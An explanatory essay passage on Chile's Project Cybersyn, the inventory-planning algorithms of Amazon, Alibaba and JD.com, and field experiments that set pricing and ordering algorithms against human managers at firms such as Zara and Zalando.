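The state computer agency, ECOM, owned four mainframes and could spare the team time on only one. But the previous government had bought 400 telex machines and never installed them, and many factories already had their own. The team linked these machines in a network called Cybernet, which was running by March 1972. Roberto Cañete, who was in charge of the network, sometimes won over reluctant managers by promising them a free telex machine.

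The London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version of Cyberstride while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. The temporary version produced its first printout on March 21, 1972. A delighted Beer sent a telex to a colleague in England, "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." The program used a Bayesian forecasting method, which updates the probabilities of several explanations as new data arrive. When a figure jumped, the program estimated the probability that the change was a passing blip, a shift to a new level or the start of a trend.

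The economic simulator, CHECO (short for "Chilean economy"), was much less successful. Beer wanted the government to use it to try out policies before adopting them. The engineers who built it, mostly in England, tested an early version against national statistics, and it failed. They blamed the failure on outdated statistics. By September 1972 they had a tentative model of the whole economy, but by Beer's own account nobody was keen to rely on its results.

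The operations room is the part most people have seen, because photographs of it look like a science fiction film set. It had seven chairs in an inward-facing circle, with buttons in the armrests for changing the pictures on the walls. The first time Allende sat down and pressed a button, he shorted the whole electrical system. Beer banned writing in the room. He also avoided keyboards because he assumed the men in the chairs could not type, and Medina takes this as a sign of who the designers expected to hold power.

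The screens displayed slides rather than computer output, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book. The prototype was ready only in late December 1972, and even then it could do very little.

### Late figures and busy managers

By May 1973 the system included 26.7% of the nationalized firms, or more than a hundred. This was quick progress for a team that had started from nothing eighteen months earlier, but not all of these firms sent their figures reliably. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered that getting managers to send data every day was even more frustrating than the computer.

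Beer's early reports promised real-time control, but each firm could send data only once a day, and the first mainframe took more than 48 hours to process them. The team moved to a less busy machine. *Beer's ideas*, a web page about his work, quotes an account of a cement factory manager who saw a coal shortage coming and travelled to the mine to sort it out. Several days later, Cybersyn sent him a notice warning that he might run short of coal. A manager with that experience had little reason to keep sending in his figures.

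In this case, Hayek's "man on the spot" had the information before the central computer reported it. But the delay came from a slow and crowded computer, so this is weaker evidence against central monitoring today than it was in 1972.

The failure of the recovery time is more serious, because a faster computer would not have fixed it. According to Medina's book, as Shalizi reports it, the staff who spotted a problem told the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. Benadof remembered that his office sent its results to the telex room without telling the interventors at all. Either way, headquarters knew about a problem before the factory had a chance to solve it. The recovery time was the one feature that made Cybersyn decentralized on paper, and it depended on office staff waiting before they passed a message on.

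Managers' recollections suggest that the system mattered little to them. The Yarur textile mill, the largest in the country, was an early test site. Patricio Taulis, its interventor for finance, recalled sending all its figures himself, perhaps with an assistant's help, and said that the workers had no idea the system existed. Vicente Poblete, its general manager, could not remember the system when Medina interviewed him in 2003. Juan Francisco Sánchez, who left the mill to work for CORFO's textile committee, recalled that daily emergencies left no time for sending in papers. These men were recalling events from thirty years earlier and had since lived through a dictatorship, but their accounts agree with a letter that the INTEC engineer Tomás Kohn wrote to Beer in April 1973. Kohn had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept". He wrote that people accepted the work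 as long as it gave them better tools for managing in the traditional way.

Workers had even less to do with Cybersyn. Beer wanted them to build the models of their own factories, since they knew the work best, and he asked the folk singer Ángel Parra to write a song to win their support. But Kohn described his own modelling as top-down and dealt mainly with engineers and managers, so much of what the workers knew about their machines never reached the model. Medina looked for workers who remembered Cybersyn and could not find any. She heard of only one factory where workers used the system, the appliance maker MADEMSA. Its interventor, Raimundo Beca, said that workers there used the production figures as a basis for rewards. Beca was also the director of ECOM, and the factory dropped the system when he left.

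### The truckers' strike

In October 1972 an association of about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike, at first to prevent the government from creating a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book, that the strike was intended to halt the economy and prepare the ground for a coup.

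Flores set up an emergency center at CORFO with about 20 telex machines. Beer estimated that the telex network carried 2,000 messages a day. People around the country reported which roads were open, where fuel and materials were, and which trucks the government could still use. Gustavo Silva, who handled energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks that remained loyal.

During the October 1972 strike, people read the messages and chose which trucks to send, and the algorithms had little or no part in it. The operations room was not ready until two months after the strike, and CHECO was still an experiment. Cyberstride was running in some form, but Shalizi concludes from Medina's account that nobody used it to coordinate the trucks. It would have been little help, because it could not choose which truck to send. It could detect that a mill was short of cotton, but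 everybody already knew the reason for the shortages.

Shalizi doubts that even the telex was essential. He thinks its main advantage over the telephone was the written record it left, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He also points out that Allende ended the strike with a political compromise that brought top generals into his cabinet. The network, which is popularly credited with breaking the strike, probably gave him more time and a stronger bargaining position.

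This was still central coordination, and it seems to have been useful. One office collected reports from the whole country and decided where a few scarce trucks should go. But this was far easier than planning an economy, because the fleet was tiny and most people could agree that food and fuel came first. Nobody knows whether regional offices that directed their own trucks would have done worse.

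The strike also led CORFO staff to start combining the incoming data into a daily report for the presidential palace, which may have been Cybersyn's most useful routine product. These reports used figures only days old, whereas Chile's economic statistics had previously taken six months to collect. They continued until September 1973.

Flores became minister of economics after the strike and soon lost much of his faith in the project. He later said the room was "not going to stop tanks and planes". Beer, by contrast, wanted to extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and politics. He proposed putting meters in people's homes so they could show whether they liked televised speeches. When the truckers struck again in August 1973, the telex network helped the government find trucks and open roads, but it could not prevent attacks on the vehicles that kept running. About 20 people had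 died by the middle of the month.

### Three readings of an interrupted experiment

The military seized power on September 11, 1973, about eighteen months after the telex network started running. Production and price figures cannot show whether Cybersyn worked. Production grew by 13.7% in the government's first year, before the system existed. Between March 1972 and March 1973, while the system was growing, prices rose by 183.3% and shortages became severe. Inflation, strikes, falling copper prices and an American credit squeeze explain far more of this economic trouble than Cybersyn could.

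Comparing the connected firms with the rest would not help much either, because the engineers did not choose firms at random. The Yarur mill, where they started early, had already received the best managers and the most government attention.

Cybersyn can be read as a successful proof of concept, since a poor country with one available mainframe gathered production figures from over a hundred firms and ran a modern statistical program on them. The American computing expert Herb Grosch had refused to believe that Beer's team could build such a model in a few months. But nobody in Chile demonstrated that the program improved any decision about production.

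Critics saw the project as an instrument of control. A Chilean news magazine called it "The Big Brother of Mr. Beer", and Grosch called the whole concept "beastly". Decades later, Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) described a tool for "powerful men" and placed the operations room inside the presidential palace. Allende asked to move it there only three days before the coup, and the move never happened. Cybersyn was a weak surveillance tool because it tracked only about six figures per factory and depended on managers who often neglected to send them. Medina nevertheless concludes that in practice it gave more power to senior managers, CORFO officials and technical experts. Beer worried that people might take his tools without his principles and turn them into "instruments of oppression". In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited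 him to build similar systems.

Evgeny Morozov's New Yorker essay *The Planning Machine*, subtitled "Project Cybersyn and the Origins of the Big Data Nation", connects the project to the present. Like Cybersyn, a large retailer gathers daily figures from many sites and looks for unusual ones. This similarity does not show that modern companies learned anything from Chile, and even a complete Cybersyn would have handled fewer figures than a single supermarket.

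The coup partly explains why Cybersyn achieved so little, and those who stress that the system was unfinished consider it the main reason. More time and a better computer would have shortened the delays and connected more firms. They are less likely to have made managers care about the figures, brought workers into the modelling or stopped the staff from alerting headquarters early.

Shalizi thinks that a finished Cybersyn would have been an early version of a dashboard, a display that tracks a company's performance and warns of sudden changes. He thinks it could not have replaced markets, since people still had to find the missing coal after the warning came. He notes that factories might have started to fudge their figures if the system had become important. Today the software would run on a phone, so each manager could have a private alarm, and there would be less reason to send the figures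 to a central office. Headquarters would need them only if it could make use of the combined data, such as by working out which other plants a shortage at one plant would affect.

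## How Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com plan their stock

Large online retailers calculate a stock plan every few days for hundreds of thousands or even millions of products, whereas Cybersyn collected figures from factories but never calculated a plan from them. The retailers' software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, calculates how much to order, and then adjusts the orders to fit the warehouses and the staff who unload the trucks. Most of what outsiders know comes from technical papers by the companies' own employees, often with academic co-authors. These papers explain the mathematics in detail but leave out many practical details for confidentiality.

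### Ordering one product

The standard method is called a base-stock policy. The retailer sets a target for each product, which is the hard part, and orders the difference between the target and what it already has, including stock on its way. If the target for a kettle is 500, with 200 in the warehouse and 100 on a truck, the retailer orders 200.

This method is optimal only under simple conditions that real suppliers rarely meet. At the large online retailer described in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024), one order may arrive in several shipments over several weeks, a supplier may send 75 units when the retailer asked for 100, and the retailer may have to round an order up to a full case.

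Newer systems therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out ordering rules, receives a score for the results and adjusts the rules to raise it. Amazon can train such a program without experimenting on its customers. The number of people who wanted a kettle last March hardly depends on how many kettles Amazon had ordered, so a simulator can replay March with different orders and work out what would have sold. Amazon has no record of the sales it missed on days when the kettle was out of stock, so it has to estimate them.

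### A price for warehouse space

Products also compete for space, and choosing all the orders jointly is too large a problem to solve directly at this scale. Planners usually use Lagrangian relaxation instead. They drop the limit on space and charge each product for the space it uses, at a price that makes the orders fit. They can then choose each order separately, because the price carries all the necessary information about the other products. This is a shadow price, like the $50 for an hour of the bakery's oven, and nobody pays it.

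Suppose products A and B share 100 units of space, and each item takes up one unit. Ordering q items of A earns 10q − 0.05q² dollars, and ordering q items of B earns 8q − 0.05q². The first item of A earns almost $10, and each further item earns about ten cents less than the one before. With no charge for space, the retailer would order A until the next item earned nothing, which happens at 100 items. For B this happens at 80. With a charge, the retailer stops when the next item earns less than the charge:

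| Price per unit of space | Best order of A | Best order of B | Space used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| $2 | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| $4 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| $5 | 50 | 30 | 80 |

At a price of $4, the orders exactly fill the warehouse. A earns $420 and B earns $240, a total of $660, and no other way of dividing the space earns more. An equal split, for example, earns $650. The price is also a measure of what more space would be worth, since one extra unit would raise the total by almost exactly $4.

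Lange's planning board would have searched for prices in much the same way, but here software takes the place of the managers, and the search finishes before anyone places an order.

The method works well for a retailer because its products share few resources. In Amazon's version, a warehouse needs only two prices a week, one for storage and one for unloading labor, however many products it holds. A retailer also doesn't use some of its products to make others, whereas the industries in Shalizi's national plan use one another's products.

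### Forecasting the price

The right price for space changes from week to week. An order placed today may arrive in a month, so the ordering rule also needs a forecast of the price at that time.

A common way to set these prices is model predictive control. The software simulates the coming weeks, searches for prices that would keep stock within the limits, and repeats this the following week with new data. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, call the resulting prices "notoriously volatile". The method also fits badly with reinforcement learning, because a learned ordering rule may use visits to the product's web page, public holidays and many other inputs, and the simulation would have to predict them all.

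Eisenach and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, propose a neural network that forecasts the prices directly. They call it a neural coordinator, and the basic training procedure is:

1. Take a period of past sales and make up a storage limit for every week of it.
2. Replay the period, with the ordering rules responding to the coordinator's current prices.
3. For each week, use hindsight to find the prices that would have kept stock within the limit.
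4. Train the network to predict those prices from what was known at the time, then start again with new limits.

In their experiments, the researchers took a shortcut and trained the network directly to respect warehouse capacity limits while keeping prices low and predictable. They invented the limits because Amazon has only one real history of warehouse capacity, and a coordinator that suited that history might fail under another.

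The coordinator uses mainly totals, such as overall stock and expected demand, to issue prices for the weeks ahead. The rule for each product uses those prices and the product's own history. Hayek thought information should be divided in roughly this way between the market and the man on the spot, although here one company owns both the coordinator and the product rules.

The researchers tested the system by replaying May 2022 to May 2023 for 250,000 products under 100 made-up storage limits. They left out the labor limit and assumed that all products take up the same space. When the warehouses started with their existing stock, the new system exceeded the storage limits by 2.4% on average, compared with 5.3% for an older combination of base-stock ordering and model predictive control. The new system also scored 1.6 points higher on profit, on a scale where base-stock ordering without any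 limits scores 100. But the learned ordering rule was already 2.1 points ahead of base-stock ordering without limits, so the extra profit came from better ordering, and the coordinator mainly kept stock closer to the limits.

### Getting several planning systems to agree

A large company has many planning systems, which different teams built for different purposes. Amazon's researchers have developed a method called consensus planning to make these systems' plans consistent without merging the systems into one program.

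*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) describes the basic version. A coordinator sends each system a proposed plan and a set of prices. Each system returns the plan that is best for it at those prices, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal. The coordinator then adjusts the plan and the prices and repeats the process. If extra units are worth less and less to every system, the process provably converges on the plan with the highest total value.

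Suppose one system plans purchases, valuing x pallets at 10x − 0.05x², and another plans the labor to unload them, at a cost of 0.05x². At an internal price of 3 per pallet, the best quantity is 70 pallets for the purchasing system but only 30 for the labor system. At a price of 5, it is 50 for both, and neither calculation requires the other system's formula.

The systems can't all take the same inputs and return the same outputs, and rewriting them would be expensive. *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents* (Maggiar, Dicker and Mahoney, 2024) therefore extends the method to a mix of three types of system. The first takes prices and returns a preferred plan. The second takes a plan and returns how much a small change to it would help. The third takes both a plan and prices.

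Amazon's researchers call this approach distributed, and the calculation is distributed. But the coordination is central, because the company owns all the systems, keeps the decision rights and aims for the highest total value across them.

Coordination is harder when it includes outside suppliers. A theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite published in 1983 implies that no scheme can always have four properties at once: the best total outcome, a reason for everyone to be honest, voluntary participation and no need for outside money. A company can give up voluntary participation among its own units, which are "forced to participate", as Bergemann and colleagues put it. An outside supplier can refuse to take part, and can also lie about its costs.

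The proposed payment makes honest reporting the supplier's best choice. Suppose the usual ordering arrangement is worth 100 to the retailer and 40 to the supplier, and a joint plan would be worth 90 and 70. The supplier pays the retailer the 10 that the retailer loses under the joint plan. The supplier then has 60 instead of 40, and the retailer still has 100. The payment depends on the retailer's figures, so the supplier gains nothing by misreporting its own.

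In this scheme the supplier gets the whole benefit, and much of the analysis is about how the retailer could keep some of it. The retailer could charge a flat fee, but that would drive away suppliers who gain less than the fee. It could also understate what the joint plan is worth to it, which would bring in more money but lead to worse plans. The retailer both takes part in the scheme and runs it, and Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit its credibility. They report no field results, so outsiders can't tell how suppliers would respond. Their analysis still supports Coase's view of the firm as a place where orders replace bargaining, because the algorithm only has to announce prices inside Amazon, whereas coordinating with Amazon's suppliers also requires a system of payments.

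### Alibaba's two rules

Alibaba owns the stock of more than 100,000 products sold on its online mall, Tmall, and keeps it in about 20 warehouses. Each of the more than one million combinations of product and warehouse needs its own orders. Since October 2025, a single machine-learning system, described in *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), has handled replenishment for all of them.

Alibaba had used reinforcement learning for part of its range since 2020, but it needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists to maintain them. Results also depended heavily on the training settings, and testing each set took about a day.

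DeepStock deals with this by building in two rules. The first is the base-stock rule, with the neural network choosing the target. This prevents the mistake of ordering a lot when the warehouse is already full. The second makes the target a weighted sum of five numbers, and the network chooses only the weights. Four are past and forecast sales, each over a short and a long period, and the fifth is a constant. A product that sells 10,000 units a week and one that sells 10 can have similar weights, so one network can serve both.

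The two rules make sensible orders easier to find without limiting what the network could learn in principle. In a test on past data, after ten rounds of adjusting the settings, the share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher when the same learning method ran without the rules, and it held stock for about six days longer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning methods as brittle, sensitive to their settings and dependent on accurate simulators, but promising when economic knowledge guides them. Alibaba's experience fits this description, since its system for a million decisions relies on a rule simple enough to apply by hand.

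### New algorithms against old ones

Almost all the live tests these companies report compare a new central algorithm with an older one. Software at headquarters recommended or made the orders in both cases, so the results measure improvements in central planning and can't show whether local managers would have done better or worse. The main exception is an earlier Alibaba test against human buyers.

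The best-controlled results come from Andaz and colleagues, who ran three trials in Amazon's American store. Each lasted several months and covered thousands of products, with a learned ordering rule for some and the existing base-stock system for the rest:

| Change against the existing system | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit score | no clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Sales | no clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
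| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no clear change |

The researchers trained the rule for the first trial in a simulator where each order arrived in a single delivery. For the other two trials, they added a model of late, split and incomplete deliveries, and the profit score improved.

A gain of about 3% is worth a lot to a company of Amazon's size, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the score is sales revenue minus the cost of the stock bought. It leaves out storage costs, and in the second trial the new rule held 11% more stock. Second, the live gains were much smaller than those in replays of past data, where the first rule beat a base-stock policy by 9.6% and the second by 17.8%. The replays and the trials used different periods and base-stock rules, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the error. Still, the neural coordinator's results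 come only from replays, and its live gains may be smaller.

Alibaba's evidence is weaker because its researchers did not assign the new system to products at random. Xie and colleagues report three results:

- In July 2024 the company tried DeepStock on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, these products had a stockout rate 0.83% lower, and each item spent 9.53 fewer days in stock. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, and products chosen at a bad moment often improve anyway.
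- In April 2025 it extended the system to all imported and 87% of domestic products, and compared the outcome with a simulation of what the old algorithms would have done. Imported items spent one day less in stock and domestic items two days less, and stockouts were about the same.
- In July and August 2025 imported products spent 20% less time in stock than a year earlier. This comparison had no control group.

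The gain for imported products fell from nine and a half days in the hand-picked trial to one day across the whole range. The one-day gain is the better guide to the system's effect on an ordinary product. The gain was larger for domestic products, partly because the system replaced a cruder algorithm there, so these results depend heavily on the algorithm used for comparison. Alibaba estimates that the lower stock saves 13.3 million yuan (around $2 million) a year in financing costs, which is a small sum for such a large company.

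### JD.com's front warehouses

JD.com, another Chinese online retailer, has eight regional centers that stock its full range. Each supplies 5 to 13 smaller "front" warehouses closer to customers. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company decides which products each front warehouse should hold and how much of each to send every day.

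The rule of stocking whatever appears in the most orders can go wrong when people buy products together. If customers usually order a printer with a cable, a front warehouse that holds only the printer can't fill the order by itself. One of the new methods therefore removes the least popular product, crosses out every past order that included it, recounts the remaining orders and repeats. The best results came from combining this method with a machine-learning forecast of each product's popularity. In a two-week test on orders from May 2024, the combination would have let 18 front warehouses fill 60.50% of orders locally, compared with 58.29% under the old rule.

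JD.com had been using a linear program to plan the daily shipments, but it could take hours to solve while new orders kept changing the stock. A neural network now sets the stock targets. In tests on past data, it raised the share of demand that front warehouses could meet to 58.59%, from 57.12% with the linear program and 57.55% with another older method. Lost sales across the region rose slightly, from 2.78% with the linear program to 2.86%, because an item sent to one front warehouse is no longer available to the others.

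Shen and colleagues report that since the company began using the system, it has saved about $22.3 million in transfer costs and $6.1 million a year in holding costs, and the share of orders filled locally has risen by 2.19%. They describe no control group for these figures, so other changes at the company may account for part of them. Companies also have little reason to publish accounts of systems that failed.

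JD.com treats each of its eight regions as a separate planning problem because a front warehouse can draw stock only from its own regional center. Amazon developed a similar arrangement, but started from the opposite approach.

### Why Amazon gave up its national network

Until 2023 Amazon ran its American warehouses as a single network, and software could fill an order from any warehouse that had the item. Despite this flexibility, by 2021 costs were rising and deliveries were slowing. Sinha, Agte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regionalize and Scale* how the company divided the country into eight regions, each of which fills most of its own orders. Amazon completed the change in March 2023.

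Their simplified example, with distances put into miles, shows how more choice can make things worse. Customers are spread evenly along a 1,000-mile road, which a truck covers in 24 hours. One warehouse is at mile 0 and the other at mile 400, and each can handle half of the orders. The software sends each order to whichever warehouse can deliver it sooner.

The warehouse at mile 400 is closer to everyone beyond mile 200, so it gets 80% of the orders and a queue builds up. The queue stops growing when the wait reaches 9.6 hours, because a customer at the far end of the road can then get a package just as quickly from mile 0. Some packages travel the whole 1,000 miles, past the other warehouse. The average delivery takes 12 hours.

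If Amazon draws a line at mile 500 and makes each warehouse serve its own half, the queue disappears, the average falls to 7.2 hours, and nobody waits longer than before. But a customer at mile 450 gets a package from the warehouse at mile 0, even though the other one is 50 miles away. If the software made an exception for every such customer, the queue would come back.

The 9.6-hour queue is a shadow price measured in customers' waiting time. *Improved Speed via Regional Fulfillment* (Hathcock, Ravi and Sinha, 2026) proves that this holds in general for a simple model of such networks. When every order goes to the quickest warehouse, the waiting times settle at the shadow prices of warehouse capacity. In principle, the software could add an imaginary 9.6 hours to the second warehouse's delivery time and divert the same orders without any real queue.

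Amazon tried shadow prices, which are imaginary charges for using scarce resources, but Sinha and colleagues report that they stopped working well as the company grew. The charges for two or more scarce resources could keep pushing each other up without settling. They also changed so often that people struggled to explain the software's choices. Fixed regions are cruder but easier to understand and check. Shadow prices therefore don't work well in every case, even inside one company with excellent data.

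After the change, the average distance between warehouse and customer fell by 15%, and the share of items that came from within the customer's region rose from 62% to 76%. The cost of serving each unit fell for the first time since 2018, by more than $0.45 in the United States. These are before-and-after figures, and Sinha and colleagues claim only that the regions "helped deliver" them. Hathcock and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation with American population data, where regions cut total delay by about 20%. However, Sinha worked on both papers, and the simulation included only one product and assumed steady demand. It therefore left out the main benefits of a national network, which can cover a shortage in one place with stock from another and offer a wider selection. *The Fulfillment Regionalization Problem* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon, weighs these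 benefits against the simplicity of regions.

Headquarters drew the regional boundaries and restricted its own software. Regional managers did not gain the right to assign orders, so the change did not decentralize control. It suggests that one central plan can become too big, even for Amazon, and that several smaller central plans may work better. About a quarter of items still cross a regional boundary, so the smaller plans depend on one another.

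## Field experiments that set algorithms against retail managers

Most companies that use algorithms to order stock or set prices let employees override the results. Researchers can use these overrides to compare an algorithm with the people who work alongside it. The company carries out the overrides for some products or stores, ignores them for others, and compares the profits. Each experiment is a small test of Hayek's argument, because an employee who overrides the algorithm may know something that the company's data leaves out, or may be wrong.

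### Vetoes and forecasts in car-parts shops

Choosing stock for a car-parts shop is unusually difficult. One retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but its average store has room for only about 25,000, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Few people with a broken-down car will wait for a back order. Shops in this industry also turn over their stock only about once a year, so there is little sales data on any single part.

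Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports a test of buyers' power to override an algorithm at a car parts retailer. The company had built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to flag parts for removal when they weren't earning enough to justify their shelf space. Its buyers, who chose the stock for stores across the United States, rejected more than half of the tool's choices. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company accepted these rejections in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and across more than 30,000 products.

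The stores that respected managers' vetoes of the algorithm were 5.77% less profitable. But for products in their growth stage, those new to the market, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%. The average effect was negative because the great majority of car parts are no longer new.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers had information about new parts that was not available to the tool. While a car is under warranty, its owner takes it to a dealer, and the dealer buys parts from manufacturers such as Bosch. These manufacturers also supply the retailer, so they learn which new parts are selling before the retailer has any sales of its own. Buyers can learn this from them in conversation, and in interviews they said such conversations happen all the time. This is close to Hayek's knowledge of time and place, because it is very useful for a short while and then goes out of date. It isn't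 tacit, though, since the suppliers presumably have it in their own records, and a retailer might be able to buy the data.

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, by contrast, merchants raised profit by an average of 4.92% when they could change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, compared with letting the system run without them (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*).

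One likely reason for the difference is that the merchants had different powers. A buyer at the car-parts retailer could cancel the tool's decision, so a wrong hunch kept a part on the shelf. In the later experiment, a merchant could change only the sales forecast, and the algorithm still made the decision. Suppose a merchant believes that a slow part will sell three times next year instead of once. A merchant with a veto can keep the part, but an algorithm given the higher forecast may still drop it because three sales are too few to justify the space.

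The merchants also had more room to help in the later experiment, which covered 17,476 parts of all kinds. The vetoes in the earlier one concerned parts that a tool had already flagged as poor sellers, and most of these had a long sales history. According to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, nearly all of the gain in the later experiment came from the fifth of parts with the highest gross margin the year before. Among low-margin parts, the merchants' changes made no clear difference or reduced profit. The gain was especially large for the 3% of parts in their growth stage. With the merchants' changes, the average squared error of the forecasts fell from 6.0 to 2.4 for these parts, while for established parts it stayed at about 2.25.

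In both experiments, people were most useful with new products. Letting them change a forecast is plausibly better than letting them change a decision, but this is less certain because neither experiment let the same merchants do both for the same parts.

The appendix also explains how a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Call the algorithm's error ε and the merchant's change η. The variance of the final error is

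var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The change adds noise of its own, var(η). It reduces the total only if it runs against the algorithm's errors strongly enough, which means that

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

Suppose an algorithm's forecast is always wrong by 10 units, half the time too high and half the time too low. A merchant moves each forecast by 10 units and picks the right direction 70% of the time. The error is zero when she is right and 20 units when she is wrong, so the average squared error rises from 100 to 120, even though her picks are better than chance. To lower it, she has to be right more than 75% of the time.

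The merchants in the experiment passed this test. Their changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the net effect was a reduction of about 1,770.

A company can also let its algorithm learn how much weight to give a person's judgment. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, which combines a laboratory experiment with a field study, this produced more accurate forecasts than letting people adjust the algorithm's output. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which summarizes a study based on a large retailer's records rather than an experiment, reports that managers improved on the model when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but did worse than the model when they had the wrong incentives or gave in to pressure from stakeholders.

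### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses software to set most of its prices. Each week the software forecasts how much of every product people in each country would buy at 15 possible discounts, and then chooses a discount between 0% and 70%. Category managers, who might be responsible for men's outdoor sportswear, can replace this with a deeper discount. They know a lot about fashion trends, but unlike the central algorithm, they don't adapt to local conditions. They always choose the same discount for every country, much as many American chains charge the same price in all their stores.

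*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on category managers' price overrides. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. A 15-day pilot covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and targeted only the half of the overrides that the company's forecasts ranked as worst for profit margins. The researchers blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products, without telling the managers. They then ran a 13-day experiment on about 650,000 products in eight countries, in which they blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had changed the price for about 7% of the product-country pairs in this larger experiment.

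| Effect of blocking overrides | Pilot, worst half of overrides | Larger experiment, products with an override | Larger experiment, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | −0.3% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −3.7% (not significant) |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | −3.6% (not significant) |

The pilot's 237% is less impressive than it looks because percentages become huge when the starting figure is close to zero, and one half of the pilot's products would have lost money if the company had allowed the overrides. But the managers were clearly giving away too much on these products.

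In the larger experiment, blocking every override cut revenue on the affected products by more than a third. The effect on profit was not statistically significant, but plausible values for those products range from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so the overrides were probably helping profit a little on average.

The average also hides a large difference between overrides. Huelden and colleagues divided them into a better and a worse half, using the same profit-margin forecast as in the pilot. Blocking the better half cut profit by 32%, while blocking the worse half raised it by about 10%, though the increase could be chance. They conclude that Zalando should use the forecast to block only the bad overrides. The company would still use its managers' knowledge, but headquarters' software would decide when.

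A forecast can be used to identify good prices set by managers, even when pricing software built on similar forecasts did not choose them. Huelden and colleagues think this is because Zalando limits its software, for example by capping how much a price can change from one week to the next, while managers can exceed those limits. If so, some of the managers' success comes from freedom that the company denied its algorithm, and a company that gave its algorithm more freedom might need managers less.

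Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Blocking discounts leaves more clothes unsold, and the cost appears later, when the season ends and they go out of fashion. The profit figures for the blocked products may therefore be too favorable to the algorithm.

### Zara's clearance sales

Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, set its clearance prices without a formula until 2007. A committee of four or five executives and two sales managers set the first prices for Spain, converted them for other countries with standard tables, and discussed changes with each country's manager. During the sale, the managers estimated how long the remaining stock would take to sell and cut the price if they expected some to be left at the end.

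Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, built a model that forecast demand and then searched for the prices that would maximize revenue. They tested it from January to March 2009 in Belgium and Ireland, which Zara chose. In Belgium the model suggested prices for 12 groups of more classic women's clothes, while managers priced eight groups aimed at younger women as they had before. In Ireland the model suggested prices for the younger women's groups and managers priced the classic ones.

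Caro and Gallien measured clearance revenue as a percentage of what the same stock would have earned at regular prices. In the rest of Western Europe, where people set all the prices, the classic groups did 2.2 points worse than the younger ones. In Belgium, where the model helped price the classic groups, they did 0.5 points better, a gain of 2.7 points. In Ireland, where the model helped price the younger groups, the classic groups did 4.8 points worse, so the younger groups gained 2.6 points. Caro and Gallien estimate that the model raised clearance revenue by about 6% overall.

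The gains were nearly equal in two countries with opposite assignments, so differences between the clothes or the countries are unlikely to explain them. But with only two treated countries, luck could still have played some part. The committee and the country managers could refuse the model's prices, and in Ireland they sometimes did, so the trial compared executives who had a model with executives who didn't. An earlier pilot of a model for distributing Zara's stock covered half of the store network in late 2006 and raised sales by an estimated 3% to 4%, Gallien told SupplyChainBrain.

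After the trial, Zara gave the pricing tool to its managers around the world in 2010, and they often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales to find out why. Managers still followed the old rule about selling out in time, and were more likely to depart from the recommended price when stock looked likely to last longer. Zara then changed the tool's display to show the revenue measure it was trying to maximize, which made no difference. When the company added a reference figure for comparison, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%.

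Store managers can be just as reluctant to follow an algorithm. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic ordering, managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it did not. A trial with researchers present may therefore overstate how well a recommendation tool works in ordinary use. A company can prevent these overrides by making the algorithm's decision final.

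### Alibaba's buyers in a pandemic

Alibaba ran a contest between its algorithms and its human buyers at Tmall Mart, its online supermarket, from August 2020 to November 2021. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, report that the algorithms kept stock levels lower and ran out of products less often. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

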